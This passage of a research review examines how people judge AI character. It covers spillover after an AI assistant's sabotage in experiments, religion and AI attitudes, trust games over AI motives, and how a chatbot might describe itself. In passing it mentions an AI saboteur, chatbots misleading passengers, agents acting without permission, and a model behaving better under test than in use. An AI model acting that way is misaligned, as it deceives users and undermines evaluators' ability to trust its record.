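| Humans in general (Study 2) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, one assistant's sabotage damaged the reputation of both chatbot and human assistants, and the difference between the two effects could have been due to chance. In the second, it made people expect more wrongdoing from all AIs but had no clear effect on what they expected from all humans. People also became less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, and their average rating fell from 4.28 to 3.65.

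Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another but humans as varied. In support, they cite 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which people generalised more from an algorithm's mistake in running a welfare programme than from a human official's.

However, the reputation of humans in general is unusually hard to damage. Participants had met thousands of humans and already expected a fair amount of wrongdoing from them, so one more dishonest office worker told them little. In Study 1, where the human group was narrower, its reputation suffered too. Study 2 broadened the group, but it also gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and had everyone rate both AIs and humans, so the experiments can't show which of these changes removed the spillover for humans.

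Reading about sabotage lowered participants' opinions of AIs more than their opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues also say that participants judged AIs more harshly, but this is true only of the size of that change, because opinions of AIs started higher and remained higher. Participants who had read about the AI saboteur expected less wrongdoing from AIs (3.61) than those who had read about the human saboteur expected from humans (4.15). They also thought AIs slightly more likely to do good things, such as saving someone in danger at a risk to themselves (4.73, compared with 4.50 for humans).

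Some spillover between AIs is reasonable. Thousands of airline passengers may be talking to copies of the same model, so if it lies to one, the others have good reason to worry. Two human employees in the same office don't share a mind in this way. The inference is much weaker for AIs that different companies built for different purposes, but participants who thought worse of AIs in general were making it.

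Participants judged the individual saboteur less harshly if it was an AI. In Study 2, they rated expected wrongdoing at 5.17 for the AI and 5.58 for the human. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot in Study 1 was judged more harshly than the human, but the averages they report show the opposite, at 4.53 for the chatbot and 5.30 for the human. So an AI that behaves badly may harm its own reputation less than a person would, but harm the reputation of its group more.

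Participants gave these ratings right after reading the story, and their opinions may have recovered within days. Neither experiment included a good deed, so it is unclear whether a passenger who finds one chatbot surprisingly honest would think better of the next one.

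## Whether religious people see AI as better or worse

Religion might well lead people to judge the same chatbot reply differently, since many faiths teach that humans have a special place in creation and that moral guidance should come from particular sources. One 2026 paper found that more religious people feel more negative about AI, and another from the same year found that they more often ask chatbots for moral advice. These findings are compatible, because people can be wary of AI and still use it.

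### More religious and more uneasy

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports that, across two surveys, people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI. The first survey measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. The second used more refined measures of religiosity and measured how far 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat.

The American survey also measured three things that might explain the link: how progressive people's moral views were, whether they believed that God created humans in his own image, and how strongly they objected to "playing God". The paper suggests that social identity and moral attitudes towards interfering with nature may play a part. But someone who objects to playing God is mainly judging the people who build AI, just as someone might object to scientists cloning sheep without thinking less of the sheep.

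Concern is also common among American churchgoers. *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestants who attended services at least once a month, found that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 28% were not. Concern was higher among those with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among the rest (55%). Lifeway counted people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe. Yet 44% of the churchgoers saw nothing wrong with their pastor using AI to help prepare a sermon, about as many as objected.

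If religious people dislike AI because it intrudes on what makes humans special, they should be much more averse to a robot that thinks and feels than to a simple machine. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) tested this idea with 391 people in a German-speaking sample and 617 Americans. Participants first rated their agreement with twelve religious statements, such as that God has given humanity an unfailing guide to happiness and salvation. They then read about a robot called Ellix, which either could think and feel or only followed its instructions, and rated how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt.

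People found Ellix eerier when it had a mind, with the average eeriness rating rising from 1.91 to 3.38 out of 7 in the German-speaking sample and from 2.40 to 3.78 in the American one. This rise was no larger among more religious participants in either experiment. In the German-speaking sample, people who were one standard deviation more religious rated both versions of Ellix about 0.28 points eerier. In the American sample, the difference was only 0.06 points, which could easily be due to chance.

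The American result probably deserves more weight, because the German-speaking participants were mostly young people recruited through chat groups and social media, and few were religious. But even the Americans averaged only 2.87 out of 7 for religiosity, so the results may not apply to very devout people.

### More religious and more willing to ask

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) predicted that religious people would be more open to moral advice from chatbots. Their paper, *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, tests this in two preregistered studies of Americans recruited through Prolific, with 348 participants in March 2025 and 347 in September. More than half were Christians. Atheists and agnostics made up about a quarter of the first sample and 30% of the second.

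Participants rated how religious they were and reported how often they prayed and attended services. They also reported how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Self-rated religiosity correlated with advice-seeking at 0.21 in March and 0.27 in September. For prayer and attendance, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.33.

These links are modest. A correlation of 0.33 means religious practice accounts for about 11% of the variation in how often people ask chatbots for moral advice. After the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics, people who scored one point higher on religious practice scored about 0.3 points higher on advice-seeking in both studies.

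The questionnaire may have strengthened the link with practice, because the questions about prayer, attendance and advice all used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more". A participant who exaggerates how often she does everything would look both more devout and keener on chatbots than she is. The question that asked participants to rate their own religiousness used a different scale, which may partly explain its weaker correlation.

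Zheng and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out why religious people consulted chatbots more. The main reason seems to be that they seek moral advice more often in general. The researchers measured this habit by averaging how often participants consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI.

| Possible explanation (September study) | Share of the link it accounts for alone | Share when all five compete |
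|---|---|---|
| Often seeking moral advice from other sources | 66% | 45% |
| Seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities | 32% | 23% |
| Deferring to authority | 32% | About 0% |
| Seeing chatbots as human-like | 26% | 3% |
| Open-mindedness on moral issues | 12% | 1% |

The last column shows each estimate as a share of the total link between religious practice and asking chatbots for advice. Only the top two explanations remained statistically clear when all five were tested together. In the March study, which compared fewer explanations, seeking advice in general accounted for about 72% of the link and perceived authority for about 21%.

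Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that isn't human, therefore mattered when Zheng and colleagues considered it alone but not in the full analysis. Participants who were more religious saw chatbots as slightly more human-like. However, people who saw chatbots that way also tended to see them as moral authorities, with a correlation of about 0.55 after controlling for religious practice. If seeing a chatbot as human-like leads people to trust its moral advice, most of that effect would appear in the full analysis as an effect of trust, so the analysis can't rule out that anthropomorphism comes first.

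Religious people could consult chatbots more without thinking better of them if they seek more advice in general. Suppose Ruth and Daniel have the same opinion of chatbots, and each is wondering whether to lend money to a brother. Ruth asks her sister, a colleague, a friend from church and a chatbot, while Daniel asks nobody. Ruth has used the chatbot more only because she seeks more advice from everyone.

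Seeing chatbots as moral authorities is closer to having a good opinion of AI, but the evidence linking it to religious practice is less consistent. In September, the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics, though it remained significant in March with the same controls. Someone who sees a chatbot as a moral authority may be crediting it only with moral competence, not with good motives.

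### Reminders of God

Surveys like these can't show whether religion itself changes how people respond to AI. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, investigated this in eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 people. They reminded some participants of God, then measured how willing participants were to accept recommendations from an AI instead of a human on things such as films, food, investment funds and dental treatment.

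*Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023), a Duke University press release, describes some of the reminders. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, people in a dentist's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. Participants who were thinking about God were more willing to consider the AI's recommendations. Cutright said they still didn't prefer AI to humans, but that the choice was probably closer to 50/50 in many situations.

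Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them how fallible humans are. In their account, people then rely less on other humans and become more willing to rely on AI. This requires only that people see other humans as less reliable than they had assumed, not that they see AI as wise or good. The researchers also tested whether AI benefits from seeming mysterious in the way that God does, and found no support for this. They reported that data from 53,563 people in 21 countries on the use of robo-advisors, programs that recommend investments, agreed with their experiments.

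The effect has not held up well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely replicated the five original online experiments and found no statistically clear effect of thinking about God on reliance on AI. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists correlations including 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00, all close to zero.

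Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not explain why the effect had disappeared. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggested that the result might have depended on how well participants followed the instructions meant to make them think about God, or on how they already felt about AI. The second explanation is plausible, since public attitudes to AI were changing quickly. But an effect that depends on these conditions is weak evidence of how religious people in general judge AI.

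Research has also suggested that reminders of God make people take more risks. *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* describes two large replications of that research, with 1,104 participants in total, and neither found the effect. This is a reason to give more weight to the failed replications of the AI experiments than to the originals, though it doesn't show that every study of this kind is wrong.

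### A robot in the temple

People may also be less willing to take religious teaching from a machine than advice on films. In 2019, the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto introduced Mindar, a robot modeled on the Buddhist deity of mercy, to preach. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, surveyed 398 visitors as they left a sermon by either Mindar or a human preacher. The visitors found Mindar less credible than the human preacher.

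The researchers did not choose who heard which preacher, and the sermons differed. Mindar turned its head and torso while delivering a 25-minute sermon with special effects, while the human preachers used no effects and gave varying sermons. The researchers therefore ran a second study in a Taoist temple in Singapore, where they randomly assigned 239 visitors to hear the same sermon from a robot or a human. Visitors who heard the robot found both the preacher and the temple less credible, and donated less, than those who heard the human (Hedrih, 2024, *Remarkable study examines the impact of real-life "robot preachers"*).

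Robot preachers averaged 3.12 for credibility on a scale from 1 to 5, somewhat below the 3.51 average for human preachers, according to Jerusalem Post figures quoted by the website Mind Matters (2023).

Part of the explanation seems to be that people see AI as having less of a mind. In a third study, 274 American Christians read a sermon and were told that either a human preacher or an advanced AI had written it. Those told it was by an AI found it less credible because they thought an AI was less able to think or feel like a human, according to Medical Xpress (2023). Jackson and colleagues argue that preachers gain credibility by making sacrifices that would be pointless for someone who didn't believe, such as celibacy, which is no sacrifice for a robot.

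Their credibility scale comes closer to measuring character than any other measure in research on religion and AI. Visitors to the temple in Kyoto rated whether the preacher was a good religious role model, whether it avoided harming others and acted fairly "because religion told them so", and whether it believed its own sermon. A visitor who thinks Mindar would never hurt anyone might still disagree with most of these statements because she doesn't think a robot has a religion. A low score could therefore mean only that visitors don't think Mindar is a believer.

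The three studies also compare robots with humans rather than more religious people with less religious people, so they don't show that religion makes people think worse of machines. An atheist might find Mindar even less credible than a devout Buddhist does. The results do show that religious settings make people notice what a machine lacks.

### Trust and worry in the same people

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* found that practising Christians are both more willing to trust AI and very worried about it. The polling firm surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December.

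| View of AI | Practising Christians | Pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust its advice on growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Concerned that it will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Concerned that it will replace pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
| Concerned that it will begin to act as a replacement for God | 65% | About 80% |

Practising Christians trusted AI more than non-practising Christians did in nearly every area of life that Barna asked about. They were also more worried than US adults overall about AI misinterpreting scripture (83%, compared with 74%). So the two findings that seemed to conflict can both hold in one survey of one country, and probably for many of the same people.

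The extra worry may come more from how much these people care about scripture than from any special suspicion of AI. The trust figure also needs careful interpretation, because it includes people who would only "somewhat" trust AI's advice. When Barna asked whether AI's spiritual advice is just as trustworthy as a pastor's, 34% of practising Christians agreed and 60% disagreed.

People respond much less favorably when asked what AI should do. The newspaper Church Times reports a Pew survey of 5,023 people in which 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about belief in God. Some people may well use a chatbot for such advice themselves and still think AI should not give it.

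Seventy-three percent of practising Christians were also concerned that AI would make people lose their faith. An experiment in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* suggests that this worry has some basis. In it, 1,400 people read about three advances in either AI or other sciences, and reading about AI lowered their religious conviction, at least temporarily. If using AI also makes people less religious, the link Zheng and colleagues found between religiosity and consulting chatbots might be stronger without that effect.

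Differences in the questions asked, together with the habit of seeking advice, explain the conflicting results better than the alternatives do. The findings only partly support one alternative, that religious belief makes people fear AI while religious practice makes them comfortable consulting it. Zheng and colleagues found stronger links with practice than with self-rated religiosity, but people who merely called themselves religious also consulted chatbots more. Lifeway found more concern among people with evangelical beliefs, but the most frequent churchgoers in its survey were also slightly less comfortable with AI: 42% of them saw nothing wrong with a pastor using it to prepare sermons, compared with 48% of those who attended one to three times a month.

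Pastors trusted AI far less than practising Christians did in every area. This is further evidence against the idea that frequent prayer and worship make people trust AI, since pastors would then be expected to trust it most. Fear for their jobs probably doesn't explain the difference, because fewer pastors than practising Christians were concerned about AI replacing them. Pastors may trust AI less because they think more carefully about what their work involves.

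Differences between countries can't explain the results either, since findings conflict among Americans and among Polish students. Kozak and Fel found in 2024 that strongly religious students in Poland seemed more likely to fear AI, according to *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). But *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the UK, reports that students who were more religious trusted AI more.

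The choice of participants might explain a little of the difference in findings. The American survey in *God or the Machine?* included only religious people, so it compared the very devout with the less devout, while Zheng and colleagues also included atheists and agnostics. Perhaps believers consult chatbots more than non-believers do, but the most devout believers fear AI most. But the Chilean sample was nationally representative, and more religious people in it were also more anxious.

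A better test would measure perceived threat, chatbot use and the general habit of seeking advice in the same people. If the habit explains most of the conflict, religious people who rarely ask anyone for advice should consult chatbots no more than other people do, however worried they are.

### Beyond Christianity

Most of the surveys cover mainly Christian populations, so the results may not apply to other religions. The temple studies are the main exception. They suggest that people doubt robots' credibility even in Buddhist and Taoist settings, although some researchers expect people in cultures influenced by Buddhism and Shinto to be more comfortable with humanlike machines.

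*My Boss the Computer* (2021) compared students' attitudes to AI managers. Among Muslims and Buddhists, the more religious students seemed more anxious about AI managers, while among Christians they seemed slightly less anxious. But these differences were uncertain. For Buddhists, the estimated effect of religiosity was −0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the true effect could easily be zero. Attitudes to AI managers in 2021 may also be a poor guide to what the same students think of chatbots now.

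Fel and Kozak (2025) found that non-believers had the most varied and intense emotions about AI. Christians had moderate emotions, slightly more positive than negative. People of other religions had slightly stronger positive and negative emotions than Christians did.

How people judge an AI may depend on its role as well as on their religion. Dong and Conway describe a study of 10,000 people, 500 from each of 20 countries, about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and religious workers. Differences between countries depended on which psychological traits people thought each job required and how far they thought AI could have them. This fits the temple studies, because people may want sincere faith from a preacher but not from an accountant.

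### Is it good or evil?

The questions in these studies covered anxiety, threat, eeriness, credibility, trust and use, and a person can answer all of them without judging AI's character. Believers were apparently not asked in any of the studies whether AI is good or evil.

Even people who fear that AI will replace God may not be judging the AI itself. Traditions that condemn idols blame the people who worship them, not the wood. A churchgoer who thinks of chatbots in this way might worry a great deal about AI but see it as morally neutral, while another might think that a chatbot is actively leading people astray. Both would count as concerned on Barna's question.

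A more general survey, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, came closer to asking about character. It asked 825 US adults whether AI systems that could perceive and feel would behave more morally towards humanity than systems that couldn't. Respondents reached no consensus on this, although 59% thought such systems would be more dangerous. Researchers could ask believers and non-believers the same two questions about the chatbots they use now.

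## How perceived goodness affects trust

People can be wary of AI and still ask it for advice, as many religious Americans seem to do. But their beliefs about its motives affect how much they will risk on it. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, found that Americans sent nearly twice as much money to an AI that supposedly wanted what was best for them as to one that supposedly wanted what was best for itself. It is much less clear that people trust an AI more for seeming human.

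### What people mean by trust

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), separates three things that are often called trust. Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement of what an AI is like. Trust is a willingness to rely on it when the outcome is uncertain, and trusting behaviour is actually relying on it.

A passenger who thinks an airline's refund chatbot is honest might feel willing to act on its word and accept its offer without checking the airline's rules. But she might also check them anyway because £400 is at stake. Another passenger might think the chatbot is dishonest but accept its offer because the queue to speak to a human is two hours long.

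None of this shows whether the chatbot deserves trust. Everett and colleagues call that actual trustworthiness and point out that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but can't program people to believe in it.

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI, because trust depends on the other party's good will or sense of commitment. In their view, a person can only rely on an AI, as she relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI as something they can trust even if the philosophers are right. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". But drivers also say that they trust their brakes, so this is weak evidence that people see good will in AI.

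### Does it work, and is it good?

According to Everett and colleagues, trust in AI depends on both performance and morality. They draw on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. Malle and Ullman divided performance into being reliable and capable, and morality into being ethical and sincere. Myers and Everett phrase performance and morality as two questions, "Does it work?" and "Is it good?"

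An AI can be competent at a task without acting morally. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) gives the example of a weapon that finds its targets reliably. That reliability may reveal nothing about its moral characteristics, such as whether it would hold fire when law and morality require it. *Assistant or Actor* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents that send emails or change files. An agent could write an excellent email but send it without permission, so the user has to judge both the quality of the email and whether the agent should have sent it.

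Many measures of trust would miss this difference. Everett and colleagues list 12 questionnaires for measuring trust in AI and other automated systems, and only six include items on both performance and morality. A questionnaire with only performance items can't identify a user who finds a chatbot accurate but devious. Including both kinds of item doesn't help if they are combined into one score. One widely used questionnaire puts "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" in a single scale, so that user could get the same middling score as someone who thinks the chatbot is honest but unreliable.

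Whether performance or morality matters more to trust seems to depend on the system. In a preprint summarised in Everett and colleagues' review, Claessens and Everett (2026) compared 20 AI systems. People's overall trust in a system was higher when they thought better of its performance or its morality. Performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. The review doesn't give the size of these differences. The pattern makes sense because a driver's main worry about a map is being sent the wrong way, while a drone could work perfectly and still kill the wrong people.

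Everett and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI. Performance predicted trust better for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for robots and chatbots, possibly because people have more reason to wonder about a machine's motives when it talks to them.

### Betting on an AI's motives

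Samson and Zaleskiewicz tested the effect of motives with a trust game. They recruited 400 people through Prolific to match the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each participant started with 10 tokens and could send any number of them to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player could then return any amount.

The other player receives three times the number of tokens a participant sends, so the participant gains only if the other player returns more than a third of them. If she sends 6 tokens, for example, the other player receives 18, and she gains only if the other player returns more than 6. Because she can lose all the tokens she sends, the number she sends is a measure of trusting behaviour.

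Participants first read a short description of the other player, which the researchers varied at random. The player was described as either a human or an AI agent, with skill at the game rated 1/10 or 10/10, and as either a "partner" who "wants what's best for you" or an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them".

| What the other player supposedly wanted | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI |
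|---|---|---|
| What was best for the participant | 6.31 | 6.32 |
| What was best for the player itself | 4.85 | 3.47 |

Good intentions raised the amount people sent to an AI by almost 3 tokens, about twice the increase for a human. High skill added about 0.7 of a token on average, with no clear difference between humans and AIs. Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected an AI's skill to matter more than its intentions.

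One suggestion is that people are especially afraid of machines that pursue their own goals. This fits the 2023 survey, in which people who saw motives in a language model also tended to see it as seeking power. However, the evidence that selfish motives count more against an AI than against a human is fairly weak (*p* = 0.04). The evidence that motives affect trust in an AI at all is much stronger.

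Like Christoforakos and colleagues, the researchers used "warmth" to mean good intentions, not a friendly tone. But motives matter unusually much in this game, because returning money takes good will and hardly any skill. Even a player rated 1/10 for skill had little chance to make a mistake. Skill would presumably matter more if the AI were diagnosing a rash. Each token was also worth only a penny, and some participants may have wondered what an AI would do with its winnings.

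### Seeming human is not enough

If people trust an AI more when it seems to have good motives, they might also trust it more when it seems to have feelings. Earlier research gives this some support. For example, people trust a self-driving car more when it has a name, a gender and a voice, even though these don't affect how well it drives. But a voice could make the car seem more intelligent as well as more able to feel, and either impression could explain the extra trust.

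For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming had 410 Americans rate ChatGPT's intelligence and experience separately in July and August 2024. Participants gave scores from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed answer and could change their own.

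The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier. It was right about 62% of the time, no better than the participants did on their own.

When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT switched more often. The researchers estimated that, among people who thought it had almost no feelings, rating its intelligence 30 points higher was associated with switching about 9 percentage points more often. Participants who saw more experience in ChatGPT switched less often, though this association was weaker. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased.

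These results count against the idea that people rely more on an AI just because it seems more human. However, comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany doesn't require sympathy, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that feelings may matter more when people want advice about a relationship or their mental health. Participants also didn't rate ChatGPT's honesty or kindness, so the experiment tested the effect of perceived mind more than that of perceived goodness.

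People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take its advice more often (−0.10).

One possible explanation is that different impressions lead to different kinds of trust. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) describes research that linked perceived intelligence to trust based on reasoning, and human-likeness to trust based on emotion. It also describes social features of an interface that made an AI seem more benevolent but no more able or principled. A user might therefore like a chatty AI without believing its factual claims. But the paper says research has not consistently linked each impression to a particular kind of trust.

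### Which comes first

Colombatto and colleagues did not vary how intelligent ChatGPT seemed, so they could not establish that perceived intelligence led people to take its advice. People who often rely on a chatbot may decide that it must be intelligent because they use it so much, or enthusiasm for AI could explain both the intelligence ratings and the advice-taking.

About half of the participants in the experiment rated ChatGPT after receiving its advice, and the rest rated it before. The two groups gave it similar average scores for intelligence (60 and 58), so 40 rounds of advice did not noticeably change how intelligent people thought it was, although a year of daily use still might.

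Cheng and colleagues found that people who chose warmer metaphors for AI trusted it more. Like any survey result based on measuring perceived goodness and trust only once, this finding can't show how trust changes, and researchers generally think that people update their trust as they watch a system behave. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges a similar limit in its own data.

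Relying on an AI could also lead people to see it as good. For example, an employee whose company makes her use an AI every day might find it more comfortable to believe that it means well.

Randomised experiments such as Samson and Zaleskiewicz's trust game can rule this out. Myers and Everett also varied how moral an imaginary AI was, and people found it more trustworthy when it was more moral. But in both studies, the researchers told participants what the AI was like. An airline passenger has to infer a chatbot's aims from what it says and does, and she may reasonably doubt what the airline tells her about them.

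### A moral adviser that people hesitate to use

People can judge an AI to be moral and trustworthy and still hesitate to rely on it. In an experiment published in 2026, participants consulted Delphi, an AI trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated both versions highly for morality and moral competence and considered them trustworthy, but were hesitant to rely on such systems in the future.

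This may be partly because Delphi gave verdicts without justifying them. Someone deciding whether to report a friend for fraud may later have to explain her decision to the friend, and "Delphi told me to" is a poor explanation. She may also feel that the decision is hers to make, even if the advice is good.

However, the participants were describing what they expected to do, and they might act differently. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural preprint that found nearly the opposite. People said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Asking people whether they trust an AI's moral advice may therefore be a poor way to measure its influence on them.

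### Good for whom?

People sometimes prefer an AI to be less moral. Everett and colleagues compare this to choosing a defence lawyer, whose willingness to break rules can be attractive. They cite evidence that people have more trust in self-driving cars that protect passengers than in those that protect pedestrians, and that people are less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust if they benefit from it. In another experiment, participants were more likely to cheat at a die-rolling task when they could delegate it to an opaque algorithm. Similarly, a landlord who wants to turn away tenants illegally might choose an AI because it won't object.

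This also makes the trust game harder to interpret. An AI that "wants what's best for you" might be kind to everyone, or loyal to you and ruthless towards other people, and either would be a good partner to send tokens to. The experiment shows that people trust an AI more when it is on their side, but not necessarily that they trust it because it is good.

### Two chatbots that seem equally honest

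Everett and colleagues argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy a system actually is. Trust can be miscalibrated when two systems seem equally good but are not.

Suppose two airlines, Heron and Plover, each have a refund chatbot that holds 1,000 conversations a month. Heron's misleads 10 passengers about what the airline owes them, and Plover's misleads 100. Both chatbots are polite and fluent, and passengers rate each 5 out of 7 for honesty. A passenger who believes a misleading answer loses £200. Checking an answer always reveals the truth but takes time that she values at £5.

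Because the chatbots seem equally honest, passengers at both airlines check one answer in five. The 200 checks at each airline cost £1,000 in total. Heron's chatbot misleads 10 passengers, and the eight who don't check lose a total of £1,600. Plover's misleads 100, and the 80 who don't check lose £16,000.

| What passengers do | Monthly cost at Heron | Monthly cost at Plover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
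| Check one answer in five at both | £2,600 | £17,000 | £19,600 |
| Check every answer at both | £5,000 | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Check every answer at Plover and none at Heron | £2,000 | £5,000 | £7,000 |

Checking costs £5 and being misled costs £200, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance of being misled is above 2.5%. The chance is 1% at Heron and 10% at Plover, so passengers would do best to believe Heron's chatbot and check everything Plover's tells them. Trusting the two equally costs them an extra £12,600 a month.

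Most of that comes from trusting Plover's chatbot too much. If passengers became more suspicious of both chatbots and checked every answer, they would save £9,600. To save the other £3,000, they would have to tell the two apart, which a general warning about AI would not help them do.

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) treats accurate assessment as a problem that comes before calibration. Passengers would find it hard to assess Plover's chatbot accurately from their own experience. If each conversation has a 90% chance of being honest, someone who uses the chatbot three times has a 73% chance of getting three honest conversations. If it misleads her, she may never find out. Colombatto and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, because the quiz didn't reveal which answers were right. Those who happened to receive more accurate advice were no more willing to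 follow it.

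## How an AI should describe its own character

A passenger who can't tell from experience whether a refund chatbot is honest could ask it, "Are you good?" The chatbot could say it is a tool with no character, claim to have good values, or report how its developers trained it, how it has behaved in tests and where it fails. The last answer is the most useful, because a model's description of its own character is a poor guide to how it behaves.

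### Calling itself a tool

In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani (2024) makes the best philosophical case for an AI to disclaim having a character. People judge each other's character partly by what they think is going on in each other's minds. Placani argues that current AI systems have no mental states and can't understand moral issues, so people shouldn't judge their character. But a user who imagines that a chatbot has a mind can call it loyal, wise or evil. She will probably then use that judgment to predict what the chatbot will do next, which makes her prediction no better founded than the judgment.

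Placani distinguishes two mistakes: attributing a trait to something that lacks it, as in "My car is angry at me," and inferring a trait from too little evidence, as in "The robot is friendly because it waved at me." A chatbot that calls itself kind encourages people to make both mistakes.

Describing an AI as a tool also directs attention to the people in charge of it. Placani worries that if people ask whether an AI is trustworthy, they will forget to ask the same about its owners and developers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, called the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for users and developers.

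However, Placani's argument counts only against claims like "I care about you", and not against claims like "I usually get refund deadlines right". She writes that anthropomorphism distorts how people reach a judgement, but not necessarily the judgement itself. A passenger might wrongly suppose that a chatbot cares about her and still be right to expect the truth from it. She could also expect the truth without imagining that it had a mind, if it had quoted the correct refund deadline a thousand times.

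One of Placani's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Health professionals compared answers to 195 patient questions and rated 45% of ChatGPT's as empathetic, against fewer than 5% of physicians' answers. Placani counts calling ChatGPT's answers empathetic as anthropomorphism, because empathy involves sharing another person's feelings. But someone can call a condolence card sympathetic without knowing whether its author felt anything, and the professionals may have used "empathetic" in the same way.

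"Tool" can also give a false impression, because the 2025 Spec required OpenAI's models to refuse some instructions, which a hammer can't do. A passenger might also assume that an airline's chatbot is *her* tool. If the airline built it on one of these models, the airline has more say over it than she does, because under the same Spec OpenAI wants the model to follow the developer's instructions when they conflict with a user's.

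### Claiming good values

A defender of the values answer can say that a person's character consists of stable dispositions, and that training gives a model them too. If a chatbot reliably admits its mistakes and declines to deceive people, "I value honesty" is a short and accurate description of it. This fits Gamez and colleagues' view of virtue as a reliable way of responding. On that view, a chatbot that denied having any values would hide the fact about itself that best predicts its behaviour.

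A statement of values can also be more informative than a list of rules. If the passenger knows that a chatbot puts accuracy above the airline's profits, she can guess how it will handle a situation that no rule covers.

Placani would object that virtue takes more than reliable behaviour. She cites Aristotle, for whom an honest person understands what honesty is and chooses it for its own sake. The disagreement is partly about the word "values", which can mean either what a system reliably does or what it cares about. A passenger who hears "I have good values" will probably think the chatbot cares.

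A more practical problem is that a dishonest chatbot would give the same answer. Suppose the passenger thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot is honest. Suppose also that 99% of honest chatbots would claim good values if asked, and so would 95% of dishonest ones. After hearing the claim, she should revise the chance that this one is honest to

(0.80 × 0.99) / (0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 0.81

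A user learns almost nothing from a chatbot's claim about its own character, although she may feel much more reassured. She may also be unable to compare the claim with the chatbot's reasoning. Some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden messages before they answer, and OpenAI keeps these from users partly because they may contain content that breaks its rules.

### Reporting its record

A report of the chatbot's record avoids this problem, because a chatbot that misleads one passenger in ten has a different record from one that misleads one in a hundred. Such a report also doesn't depend on whether machines have minds. Placani could accept "I gave the wrong amount in 3% of test conversations", and so could someone who thinks that chatbots have virtues.

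Developers run many of a model's tests after training has finished, so the model doesn't learn the results. Someone has to supply them, for example in the instructions that the airline gives the chatbot before each conversation. Without them, the model may well generate a plausible but made-up figure.

Developers also choose which tests to run and which results to mention, and a model could behave better in a test than it does with customers, so a record is only as reliable as the testing behind it. But a passenger, a journalist or a rival airline can question a figure in ways they can't question a statement such as "I have good values".

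### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is built around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

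According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that is truthful about what it does can't leave out its misconduct. The new Spec also discourages telling people what the model thinks they want to hear, which would include answering "yes" just to calm a nervous passenger.

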